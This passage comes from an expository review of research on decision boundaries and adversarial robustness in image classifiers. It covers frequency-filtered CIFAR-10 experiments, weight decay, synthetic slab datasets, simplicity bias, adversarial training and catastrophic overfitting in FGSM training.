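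Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues connect this with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. In their account, decision boundaries exist only as long as the network keeps training on the features that "hold them together". They point out that the high-frequency boundary disappeared even though it did not reduce accuracy on low-pass images.

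The third stage adds less than it seems to, because a network trained for 30 epochs on high-pass images will learn to classify them whether or not it could before. To show that part of the old boundary had survived, the experiment needed to compare it with a new network trained for the same 30 epochs. The second stage is more puzzling. The network already labelled most low-pass images correctly, and those images contain no high frequencies. Some part of the training procedure must have moved the boundary away, but it is not obvious from the data which part.

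### A theorem about directions the data never use

One theoretical result suggests that an unused direction should keep its sensitivity. Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi proved it in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, the work that the discussion of leftover starting weights drew on. Their network has d inputs and m hidden units:

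N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The output weights uᵢ are fixed at ±1/√m. The first-layer weights wᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and only they change during training. All the training data lie in a subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ dimensions that no training example enters. Take a point x₀ in P at which k of the m hidden units are active. With probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

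√(kℓ / (2md)).

The bound does not depend on the number of examples or the length of training, because the part of each wᵢ perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value.

Low-pass CIFAR-10 fits the assumption about the data, since ℓ = 2,304 of its d = 3,072 dimensions are empty. If half the network's units are active, the part of the gradient in the empty directions has a length of at least 0.43. If that slope stayed constant, moving the input a distance of about 12 along that part of the gradient would be enough to bring a score of 5 to zero. For comparison, an image whose input values are all about 1 in size has a length of about 55.

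The slope need not stay constant, so Melamed and colleagues prove a second theorem about the boundary itself. They build one direction z from the outer parts of the weights, adding those of units with a negative output weight and subtracting those of units with a positive one. In many empty dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so each unit responds mainly to its own contribution to z. Moving along z therefore raises the units that vote against the positive class and lowers those that vote for it. With its sign reversed where necessary, the same z flips the label of any point in P, and the length needed is at most

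8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units that push against the current label. The proof needs ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For low-pass CIFAR-10 this allows no more than seven hidden units. The authors describe this requirement as a technical limitation of the proof.

Their experiments go further than the theorems. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, then attacked 200 points in directions inside and outside that subspace. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights moved the decision boundary farther from the points in directions outside the subspace, but made almost no difference inside it. A five-layer network trained on seven points along a line also had a boundary close to the points in the direction off the line.

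*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) distinguishes such off-manifold changes, which lead out of the region where data occur, from on-manifold changes, which stay inside it. The theorem is a counterexample to the claim that networks create boundaries only where they find useful features, because the data do not determine where these boundaries lie. It is less clear how much the theorem matters for ordinary photographs, which do not lie exactly in a subspace. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and the remaining directions contain little variation, but some. Haldar and colleagues also cite two studies in which projecting the data onto fewer dimensions did not make networks more robust, though it should have if empty directions were the main source of adversarial examples.

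### Whether weight decay explains the invariance

Melamed and colleagues offer one way to reconcile their theorem with the low-pass experiment, which seems to contradict it. The theorem assumes training without a penalty on large weights. With weight decay, every training step shrinks each weight by a small fraction. In the empty directions no gradient opposes this shrinking, so after T steps with learning rate η and decay strength λ, the part of each weight in those directions is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its starting value. The upper limit on the gradient perpendicular to the data falls by the same factor.

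Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but used none in the synthetic experiment with one useful direction. On CIFAR-10, 50 epochs in batches of 128 images come to about 19,550 steps. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.21 and fell again, averaging about 0.105. Their momentum of 0.9 carried part of each step over into the following ones, which made the decay act about ten times as strongly. Each step then shrinks an unused weight by about 0.05%, and the whole run shrinks it by a factor of nearly 30,000. For the MNIST networks the factor is about 1,600. Decay on this scale would erase the random starting weights that the theorem depends on.

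The low-pass result is therefore compatible with the theorem, but its explanation is uncertain. The networks may have become invariant because the data contained nothing to learn at high frequencies, or because weight decay removed whatever the data did not keep in use. The second explanation is a version of the paper's account, in which features hold the boundary in place, but the boundary would then disappear because of weight decay, and a network trained without it might keep the boundary.

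The calculation applies less directly to convolutional networks. A fully connected first layer has separate weights for every direction in the picture, so some can go unused. A convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels, and its response to high frequencies depends on the same few weights as its response to low ones. Training on smooth pictures changes all of these weights, but only slightly in the combinations that detect fine detail. Neither the theorem nor the decay formula exactly predicts how such a network will respond to frequencies absent from its training data.

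Of the two experiments that continued training on low-pass pictures, the one with the ordinary DenseNet-121 is the paper's best evidence that the data can remove a boundary without help from weight decay. The network mislabelled nearly three quarters of the low-pass test pictures when the extra training began. It presumably did badly on low-pass training pictures too, so the loss would have pushed it strongly away from relying on high frequencies. Weight decay would have had little effect in a few epochs at a small learning rate.

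In the forgetting experiment, the network had already trained on low-pass pictures and scored 86.59% on the test set, so training had much less error to correct. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell steadily over 30 epochs. With the same weight decay, momentum and batch size as before, an unused weight would shrink to about 23% of its original value. In a linear classifier, that would put the boundary about four times as far away. Weight decay could account for a good part of the forgetting, and ordinary interference from the new training steps for the rest.

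Stronger weight decay may not make networks more robust overall. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. When vision transformers, which are image networks built without convolutions, were trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions and their features overlapped more. The paper argues that this can make a network easier to attack. Weight decay may therefore move the decision boundary farther from the data in directions where the data don't vary, while bringing it closer in directions where they do.

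The direct test would be to train the same DenseNet-121 on low-pass CIFAR-10 with several strengths of weight decay, including none, and compare the high-frequency margins. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report no such runs. Their closest experiment used a synthetic dataset with two competing features, where adding a weight decay of 10⁻³ hindered training so much that the network reached only 50% accuracy on its own training data, no better than guessing between the two classes.

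## Small shifts of the training points that redirect the boundary

The filtering experiments deleted whole bands of frequencies, so the large shift in the boundary is not surprising. Adversarial training also changes the margins a great deal, though it shifts each picture only slightly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduced this kind of effect in a second synthetic dataset, in which a network can separate the classes in two different ways.

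Each sample is again a randomly rotated list of 100 numbers, and 98 of them are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The other two depend on the label y:

x₁ = εy

x₂ = 20k if y = +1, and 20(k + ½) if y = −1.

Here k is a random whole number from −3 to 2. With x₁ plotted horizontally and x₂ vertically, the positive samples form a column of six spots at x₁ = ε, at heights −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40. The negative samples form a second column at x₁ = −ε, at heights −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. Going up, the spots alternate between the classes every 10 units. The noise spreads each spot into a slab that extends in the other 98 directions.

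A network could separate the two columns with one vertical line, at a distance of ε from every sample. It could also ignore x₁ and use eleven horizontal lines, one midway between each pair of neighbouring slabs, which leaves every sample at least 5 away from the boundary. Combining the two would barely increase this distance, because the closest samples of opposite classes in this plane are 2√(25 + ε²) apart. At ε = 0.5, no correct boundary can stay more than 5.02 away from all of them.

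### The switch and the controls

The researchers trained the ten-layer network from the first experiment on versions of this dataset with different values of ε, then measured the median margins of 1,000 samples along u₁ and u₂, the input directions that carry x₁ and x₂. For ε below 0.2, the network was almost invariant along u₁ and used the alternating pattern along u₂. For ε above 0.5, it separated the classes with a flat boundary that depended only on u₁. The paper describes the transition as sharp.

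Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 moves each training sample by 0.3, while the noise in a sample typically has a length of about 10. The movement is entirely along u₁, but it removes the boundaries the network had formed along u₂.

At ε = 0.5, the flat boundary lies 0.5 from the samples, a tenth of the distance that the alternating pattern allows. (If ε was again the distance between the class centres, as the first experiment's figures suggest, the flat boundary is only 0.25 away.) The alternating pattern would still classify every sample correctly, because it does not depend on ε. Training therefore does not maximise the margin in input space. The theorem by Soudry and colleagues compares only straight boundaries, so it doesn't apply to the choice between these two patterns. For neural networks, the theorems that Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) review in *The Rich and the Simple* concern a different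 kind of margin, which measures the network's score relative to the size of its weights. This margin can be large even when the boundary is close to the inputs.

Repeating the experiment with other random seeds, or with fixed starting weights, gave the same results. Test accuracy was 100% for ε below 0.5 too, so the alternating boundary does not come from memorised noise. The weight-decay control is much less informative, since the network with decay never learned its training data. Every run used the same type of network and 500 passes through the data, so the values 0.2 and 0.5 might change with a different network or training length.

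### Whether training favours connected class regions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to place all training samples of a class in one connected region, with a straight path between any two of them where possible. The flat boundary achieves this because a straight line between two positive samples stays on the positive side. With the alternating pattern, a line from the positive slab at height 0 to the one at height 20 has to cross the negative region around height 10. On their account, a solution with straight paths is hard to find while the two columns nearly touch, and much easier to find at about ε = 0.5.

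The conjecture builds on *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), a study of ImageNet classifiers by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They took two inputs with the same predicted label and looked for a path between them that stayed inside the class region, starting with the straight line. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point inside and repeated the procedure on both halves. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, and for every pair in two further sets of 1,000 in which one image was an adversarial example or altered random noise. Straight paths sometimes left the region. A random mixture of two images from the same region kept the label about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually did not. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the lines examined between test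 pictures of ships stayed entirely within the ship class.

More recent evidence also points to well-connected regions. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of one class into a closed loop and searched for a surface that filled the loop without leaving the class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. On CIFAR-100, they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones, which suggests that training makes regions easier to connect. However, they had to adjust the untrained networks' scores first, because an untrained network assigns almost every input to one class. A failed search also does not prove that no surface exists.

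In none of these studies could a network form either connected or disconnected regions with equal accuracy. With the slab data it could, and the result at small ε counts against the conjecture. A flat boundary would connect both classes at any ε above zero, but below 0.2 the network cut each class into six strips. Its architecture did not force it to form connected regions. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves, under conditions on the activation function, that a network can form only connected regions if none of its hidden layers is wider than its input. This network has 500 units per layer for 100 inputs. The conjecture can hold only if connected solutions are sometimes too hard to find, and it includes no measure of difficulty that would predict when a network switches to disconnected regions.

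### Simplicity bias

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention a competing explanation from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which studied how training tends to find simple solutions even when complex ones would work as well or better. The paper defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of that feature alone. u₁ needs one piece and u₂ needs eleven.

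Their synthetic data have 50 dimensions, again rotated at random. One coordinate is simple and the other 49 are more complex, but each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, they scrambled some of them by giving each test sample the values of another, randomly chosen sample. They measured how well the network's scores still ranked positive samples above negative ones using AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. They also made an image version of the data, in which each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph.

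| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with the simplest scrambled | AUC with all others scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate | 49 coordinates with five slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab coordinate | 49 coordinates with seven slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit, 0 or 1 | Photograph, car or truck | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The results cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks for the synthetic data, and four convolutional architectures for the pictures. All of these networks relied on the simplest feature and ignored the rest. The complex features were learnable. Without the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of samples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, and a GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

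As in the slab experiment, this leaves the boundary closer than it needs to be. A classifier that averaged all d coordinates would have a margin growing with √d, while the trained networks' margins stayed about the size of a single feature. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and Gaussian noise. After a constant number of training steps, its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, which have hardly moved from their random starting values.

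The bias can also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the researchers made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of samples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while each seven-slab coordinate still gave 100%. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six fully connected networks. The best networks still used only the linear coordinate and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they must have memorised many of the ambiguous samples.

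The second row of the table helps separate the two explanations. A boundary that follows one five-slab coordinate cuts both classes into strips. In 50 dimensions, the strips of each class could be joined by going around the other class, but the networks did not use the other coordinates to do this. A preference for simplicity would produce this result, while a preference for connected regions would not. However, the scrambling test only covers values that occur in the data, so the strips might still join somewhere far from any sample.

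Simplicity alone cannot explain the slab experiment either, because it predicts a flat boundary at every ε above zero. The missing factor is probably the size of the features. Shah and colleagues gave all their features the same range, from −1 to 1, and the same gap between the classes. In the slab data, x₂ has a standard deviation of 34.5 and x₁ has one of ε, so the ratio between them is 69 at ε = 0.5 and 173 at ε = 0.2. If learning time grows with the square of this ratio, as in the simpler models of Haldar and colleagues, x₁ would take about six times as long to learn at ε = 0.2. By then the network may have fitted the slabs, leaving too little loss to drive further learning. If so, the switch should move to smaller ε with longer training, but neither study reports this test.

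### What later work adds

The choice of training algorithm can weaken the bias. Vasudeva and colleagues based a dataset on the slabs of Shah and colleagues, with one cluster of points for the negative class and two for the positive class. Gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer produced a straight boundary that used a single coordinate. Adam, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, produced a bent boundary close to the best possible one.

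They also trained ResNet-based models on pictures of a digit above a photograph, with the digit matching the label in only 95% of training pictures. They grouped the test pictures by whether digit and photograph agreed, and recorded accuracy in the worst group. With the digit blacked out, worst-group accuracy was 1.7% after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard algorithm, and 20.6% after Adam. Guessing would give 50%, so the Adam network still depended heavily on the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data and testing on the full pictures raised accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. The earlier layers had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs, even in the SGD network, whose output hardly used that information. Margins measure the output's invariance to a feature, and a network whose output is invariant may still represent that feature.

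Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on their synthetic data with Adam or RMSProp, a related algorithm, still used only the simplest coordinate. The results are compatible because the simplest feature predicted every label in that experiment, while the digit in the later experiment did not.

The amount of data may matter too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex rule is preferred once it shortens the description of the labels by more than it adds to the description of the rule. It predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and reports this shift on a partly synthetic benchmark. The noisy linear coordinate is a hard case for this account. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training samples were ambiguous, and recording their labels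 one by one takes 4,000 bits. A seven-slab rule needs a direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds, or about 560 bits at ten bits per number. An ideal compressor would already have chosen the slabs, unless it measured the complexity of a rule very differently.

This is hard to apply to photographs, where nobody can count the linear pieces that a feature needs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias depend on carefully controlled datasets, and Shah and colleagues conjectured that the bias extends to other data. Later experiments found that, for residual networks, the orientation of the data can also matter more than the simplicity of the boundary.

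### One hundred shifted photographs

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested small shifts on a real image classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They picked 100 of the 50,000 training pictures at random and used DeepFool to move each one just across the network's boundary. They then continued training with the shifted pictures in place of the originals, keeping the original labels. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

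The boundary moved much further away from the 100 shifted pictures in the direction of the original shift, but far less near 1,000 unchanged pictures. A network's boundary can therefore change near 0.2% of the training data while most of the rest stays in place. The researchers compare this with support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on only a few training points. In a support vector machine those are the points closest to the boundary, but in a neural network they need not be, which makes them much harder to identify.

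This effect follows partly from the design, because each shifted picture lay just on the wrong side of the boundary and the network could fit it only by moving the boundary past it. The paper does not include a comparison with 100 random shifts of the same length, which would show how much of the change depends on the adversarial direction. In addition, the reported growth is along the shift itself, whereas in the slab data a shift along u₁ changed the boundary along u₂.

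## What adversarial training does to margins in different directions

Replacing 100 training pictures with slightly shifted copies moved a network's boundary near those pictures. Adversarial training replaces every picture this way at every step. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margins of three adversarially trained networks, using the same DCT blocks as before. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks themselves and took the ImageNet network from a public software library. The attack was PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of each shift, listed below as the radius. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

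| Dataset | Network | Radius | Attack steps | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 2 | 7 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 1 | 7 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3 | 20 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

All three adversarially trained networks had larger margins than their ordinarily trained counterparts, and the increase was largest at high frequencies. This is odd on ImageNet because the ordinary ResNet-50's boundary was already much further away at the highest frequencies than the length of any training shift. Even a shift entirely in those frequencies would not have reached the boundary for a typical picture.

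On MNIST and ImageNet, uniform scaling could explain part of the pattern. The high-frequency margins were already the largest before adversarial training, so doubling every margin would also have increased them the most. CIFAR-10 is a better test because the ordinary network's curve is nearly flat, and doubling every margin would leave it nearly flat. The adversarially trained network's curve rises towards the high frequencies, so on CIFAR-10 the training changed the shape of the boundary as well as its distance from the data.

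The size of the increase is less certain, because DeepFool's error differs between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

### Low-frequency shifts, high-frequency invariance

The researchers recorded the training shifts for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in every epoch while the DenseNet-121 trained. They split each shift's energy, its squared length, among the DCT blocks and plotted the 95th percentile for each block. Nearly all the energy was at low frequencies throughout training. Even the 95th percentile was tiny at high frequencies, so at least 95% of the pictures hardly moved in those directions, yet the margins grew most there.

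Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this as follows.

1. The attack shifts the training pictures, mostly in low-frequency directions.
2. Training is very sensitive to the exact positions of its samples, so it converges to a different boundary.
3. The new boundary no longer uses some high-frequency features that an ordinary network would have used.
4. With no feature to hold it in place, the boundary recedes in those directions and the network becomes invariant there.

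The recorded shifts establish the first step, and the margin curves establish the final invariance. The two steps between them are inferences supported by the slab dataset.

The slab experiment shows that a small shift in the data can change the boundary in an orthogonal direction, but it does not imply that adversarial training will increase the high-frequency margins. The boundary along u₂ disappeared when the classes moved further apart along u₁. An adversarial shift pushes a sample towards the other class, which corresponds to moving the slabs closer together. When the slabs moved closer together, the network started using u₂.

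There is also a simpler explanation. If a network in adversarial training begins to rely on a high-frequency feature so weak that a shift of length 1 can reverse it, PGD will shift images in that direction, the loss will rise, and the next updates will reduce the network's reliance on the feature. Once the network stops using the feature, shifting images in that direction no longer raises the loss, so the recorded shifts contain little high-frequency energy. On this account, the low energy at high frequencies results from the network's invariance and is not evidence that something else caused the invariance.

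The recorded energies are compatible with both explanations. Restricting the training attack to low frequencies could distinguish between them. If the high-frequency margins still grew, the growth would have to come from shifts in orthogonal directions. The 2020 paper does not report this experiment.

### Adversarial training on swapped pictures

The researchers repeated the adversarial training on images whose low and high frequencies they had swapped. For a fair comparison, the attack had to be allowed the same changes in both versions. Swapping the frequencies preserves the attack's radius but not the limits on pixel values, so they required every change, once swapped back, to respect both the radius and the pixel limits in the original image. No simple formula enforces the two together, so they alternated between enforcing each one for five rounds, which leaves a small error.

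When a convolutional network was trained with PGD on swapped CIFAR-10 images, the adversarial perturbations had nearly all their energy at high frequencies throughout training. The margins also flipped and were now largest at low frequencies. This reversal was not visible after ordinary training, when the margin curve was nearly flat. The frequencies of the perturbations therefore depend on the data and are not always low for a convolutional network.

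The accuracies are less symmetrical. The table gives accuracy under attack for networks trained and tested on each version.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary pictures | Swapped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 76.01% | 74.68% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 80.26% | 81.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 50.15% | 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 52.38% | 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 54.86% | 42.32% |

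On CIFAR-10, the swap lowers accuracy under attack by 12.5 to 15.1 points, while in ordinary training it lowers accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Because the swap is reversible, a classifier with the higher accuracy also exists for the swapped pictures, but training did not find it. The paper does not discuss the gap. The untuned settings and the approximate projection may explain some of it, but a drop this large in all three networks suggests that convolutional networks find robust features more easily when those features lie at low frequencies.

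### When the margin is too large

Adversarial training lowered the DenseNet-121's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points. Giving up the high frequencies explains at most 4.5 points of that drop, since that is how much accuracy the same architecture lost when it was trained and tested on images with no high frequencies. The rest must come from losing other useful features or from training becoming harder.

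A large margin can be an error. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways a classifier can fail near an image. An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction but not the true label, because the classifier is too sensitive. An invariance-based adversarial example changes the true label but not the prediction, as when a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8 and the classifier still returns 3.

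Their argument concerns how distance is measured. Take a picture x and two altered versions of it, a and b. A person sees a different class in a but the same class as before in b, even though b is further from x. A classifier whose prediction stays constant out to the distance of b mislabels a. If its prediction changes within that distance, some picture there may well be an ordinary adversarial example. No single radius avoids both errors. Both could be avoided with a distance under which every change that preserves the class is shorter than every change that alters it, but they show that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

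Adversarial training with a given attack radius requires the same margin in every direction around an image, but the true label changes quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. Their strongest example is a network with a certified accuracy of 87%, which means that for 87% of test pictures there is a mathematical proof that no change within the radius alters the correct prediction. The researchers altered pictures within that radius and asked people to label the results. The network's labels matched people's labels for 63% of the pictures altered by an automatic procedure (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and 12% of those altered by hand.

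The 12% is a worst case, because the researchers drew those pictures to change what people see. The digits also suit the argument, because their certified radii are large compared with the difference between some digits. A shift of length 1 in a CIFAR-10 photograph rarely turns a cat into a truck, so the harm there probably comes more from lost features than from mislabelled neighbours. Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and persist even under shifts that change what a person would call the picture. A classifier that uses one can score well on both clean and attacked test pictures while being far too invariant.

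### Training against a single step

Each PGD step requires another pass forwards and backwards through the network, so adversarial training with seven steps takes several times as long as ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

The fast gradient sign method changes every input number by exactly ε, in the direction that raises the loss L according to its gradient at x. If the loss were linear around x, this would be the strongest attack that changes no number by more than ε.

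Networks trained against FGSM gain robustness at first. *SORA* (2026) describes how their accuracy against PGD can then fall to 0% within a few epochs while their accuracy against FGSM rises sharply, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found that starting FGSM's single step from a random point prevented it, but later work showed that it returns at larger ε.

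Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, the first author of the margin study, suspected that the collapse depends on which features the data offer. With a mostly different team, he tested this by adding a feature of known strength to the pictures. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, changed every CIFAR-10 picture x with label y into

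x̃ = x + β v(y).

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y. The ten patterns are low-frequency DCT patterns rounded to −1 and +1, so adding one scaled by β changes every input value by exactly β. A network can predict the label from the pattern alone. The network tested was a variant of ResNet-18, trained against FGSM for 30 epochs and evaluated with PGD, using 50 steps from each of 10 random starts.

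At ε = 8/255, FGSM training already collapses on ordinary CIFAR-10, and it also collapsed here for most values of β. The results at ε = 4/255 and 6/255 are more informative because FGSM training does not collapse there on the original images. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and was about as robust as without them. When β was much larger, it used only the patterns and was very robust. When β was close to ε, accuracy under PGD dropped to zero.

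### Why the middle strength is the dangerous one

A simplified case with two classes shows what is special about β ≈ ε. Let the pattern be a unit vector u, added for one class and subtracted for the other, and let y = ±1. A classifier that looks only along u has a margin of

β + y(u·x).

The second term is the part of the original picture that lies along u, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose its size never exceeds γ. If β is greater than γ, the classifier labels every picture correctly. The 2022 paper proves that the classifier withstands all shifts of length ε only if β is at least ε + γ.

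The same formula gives a lower limit of ε − γ on β. Below that limit, an attack can reverse the pattern in every picture, so the pattern is useless for robust classification. If β is between ε − γ and ε + γ, the pattern withstands the attack in only some pictures, so a robust network has to combine it with features of the photograph itself.

They tested this explanation by removing each photograph's component along the ten patterns before adding a pattern. This makes γ zero in the formula, so the middle range disappears. When they retried the earlier combinations of β and ε on these pictures, none caused a collapse. The networks ignored the patterns when β was below ε and ignored the photographs when β was above ε.

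The researchers also prove that such a combination can be unavoidable. In their construction, a threshold on one coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but half the samples lie within ε of the threshold. The other coordinates are zeros and ones, and the parity of the number of ones in a certain subset of them gives the correct label for samples near the threshold and the wrong label for those far from it. A robust classifier must use the threshold coordinate for the distant samples and the others for the near ones, which no linear classifier can do.

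### Directions before and after the collapse

With ε = 6/255 and β = 8/255, FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 8. To see which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images with the patterns, on the original images, and on images with the wrong class's pattern. A network trained in the ordinary way had nearly perfect accuracy on the first set, no better than chance on the second and close to zero on the third, so it used only the patterns. A network trained against PGD used both the patterns and the original images' features. The FGSM network also used both until epoch 8, then behaved much like the ordinary one.

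The FGSM shifts changed direction at the collapse. Before it, they were clearly aligned with the planted pattern, and most of their energy was at low frequencies. Afterwards, they were no more aligned with the pattern than a random vector would be, and their energy moved to high frequencies. PGD still found adversarial examples, but these no longer pointed along the patterns either, even though the network now depended on the patterns more than ever.

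After the collapse, the boundary lay within ε of the pictures in directions that carried no planted information, which is a problem for the idea that nearby boundaries reveal the features in use. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, but AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, found them. DeepFool also follows gradients, so it might measure large margins for such a network where the true margins are small.

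The team infers that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut. To be robust, the network must combine the easy pattern with harder features from the photographs, which makes its output less linear. Once the output is non-linear enough, the single FGSM step no longer finds harmful shifts. Training then no longer penalizes a lack of robustness, and the network returns to using the easy pattern alone. The planted data support this well, and the effect also appeared on four other datasets, in a larger network, and with ten random patterns in place of the low-frequency ones. When the length of the shift was limited, the effect occurred at ε = 1.5 but not at 1.

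The paper argues that features are the most likely cause of the collapse in general, but it has less evidence for unmodified images. Its main test applied FGSM and PGD training to the low-pass version of CIFAR-10 from the 2020 study. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Training attack | Original pictures | Low-pass pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 85.6% / 0.0% | 81.1% / 47.0% |
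| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 80.9% / 50.6% | 80.3% / 49.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 76.3% / 0.0% | 78.6% / 0.0% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.0% / 29.2% | 66.9% / 28.4% |

Deleting the high frequencies prevented the collapse at 8/255, but no filter width prevented it at 16/255. High-frequency features therefore contribute to the collapse in some settings but are not its only cause.

In the PGD rows, a PGD-trained network lost about one point of accuracy or less without high frequencies, both clean and under attack, while ordinary networks lost about five points of clean accuracy. A network trained against PGD evidently gains little from the high frequencies of CIFAR-10. The 2020 margin curves suggested the same, but this comparison does not involve DeepFool.

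*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the single step lowers the loss of a few training examples instead of raising it. Penalising changes in these abnormal examples during training prevented the collapse. These results fit the shortcut account, but they would also fit any other account in which the slope at x no longer predicts the nearby loss well.

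### Which features survive

No one has a list of the features in natural images, so recent studies either use data with known features or look for signs of particular kinds of feature. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data that contain 70 features an adversary can easily reverse, and varies how rarely each feature is active. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at every level of rarity. At two of these levels, an ordinary model had room for every feature and dropped none, so lack of space cannot explain the loss.

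That is the clearest evidence that adversarial training can select features by their fragility alone. But it comes from a small artificial setting, and the pattern was less clear on data with less structure. The features of photographs are unlikely to divide so neatly into robust and fragile ones.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It uses a single number to measure how much the features behind the network's scores for different classes overlap. In single-step training, the network had learned some shared features by epoch 10 and relied on them most when it was most robust. After catastrophic overfitting, the overlap fell to 2.1 and accuracy under attack fell to nearly zero, so the network had lost almost all of its shared features. By contrast, the planted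 patterns of 2022 each belong to a single class, and the collapsed networks kept them.

Researchers also use adversarial training to measure how much fragile features contribute to accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) trains medical image models with TRADES, a variant that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on an image and on its attacked version. The measurement is possible because the weight on this penalty controls how much the model can rely on fragile features.

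Selecting features does not account for all the robustness that adversarial training produces. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images should give a robust network if fragile features in the data were the whole problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that such a network reaches only 2.0% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The rebuilt images may still contain some fragile features. But adversarial training also tests directions in which the data carry no information, such as those where the random starting weights leave a slope, and ordinary training on the rebuilt images does little to flatten these slopes.

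## Convolutional networks on the same easy task in different orientations

Convolutional networks lost accuracy on frequency-swapped pictures, which suggests a bias in the architecture or the training settings. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied such a bias directly in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020). They returned to artificial data with a single useful direction, this time varying the direction.

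### One task in a thousand orientations

Each sample is a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

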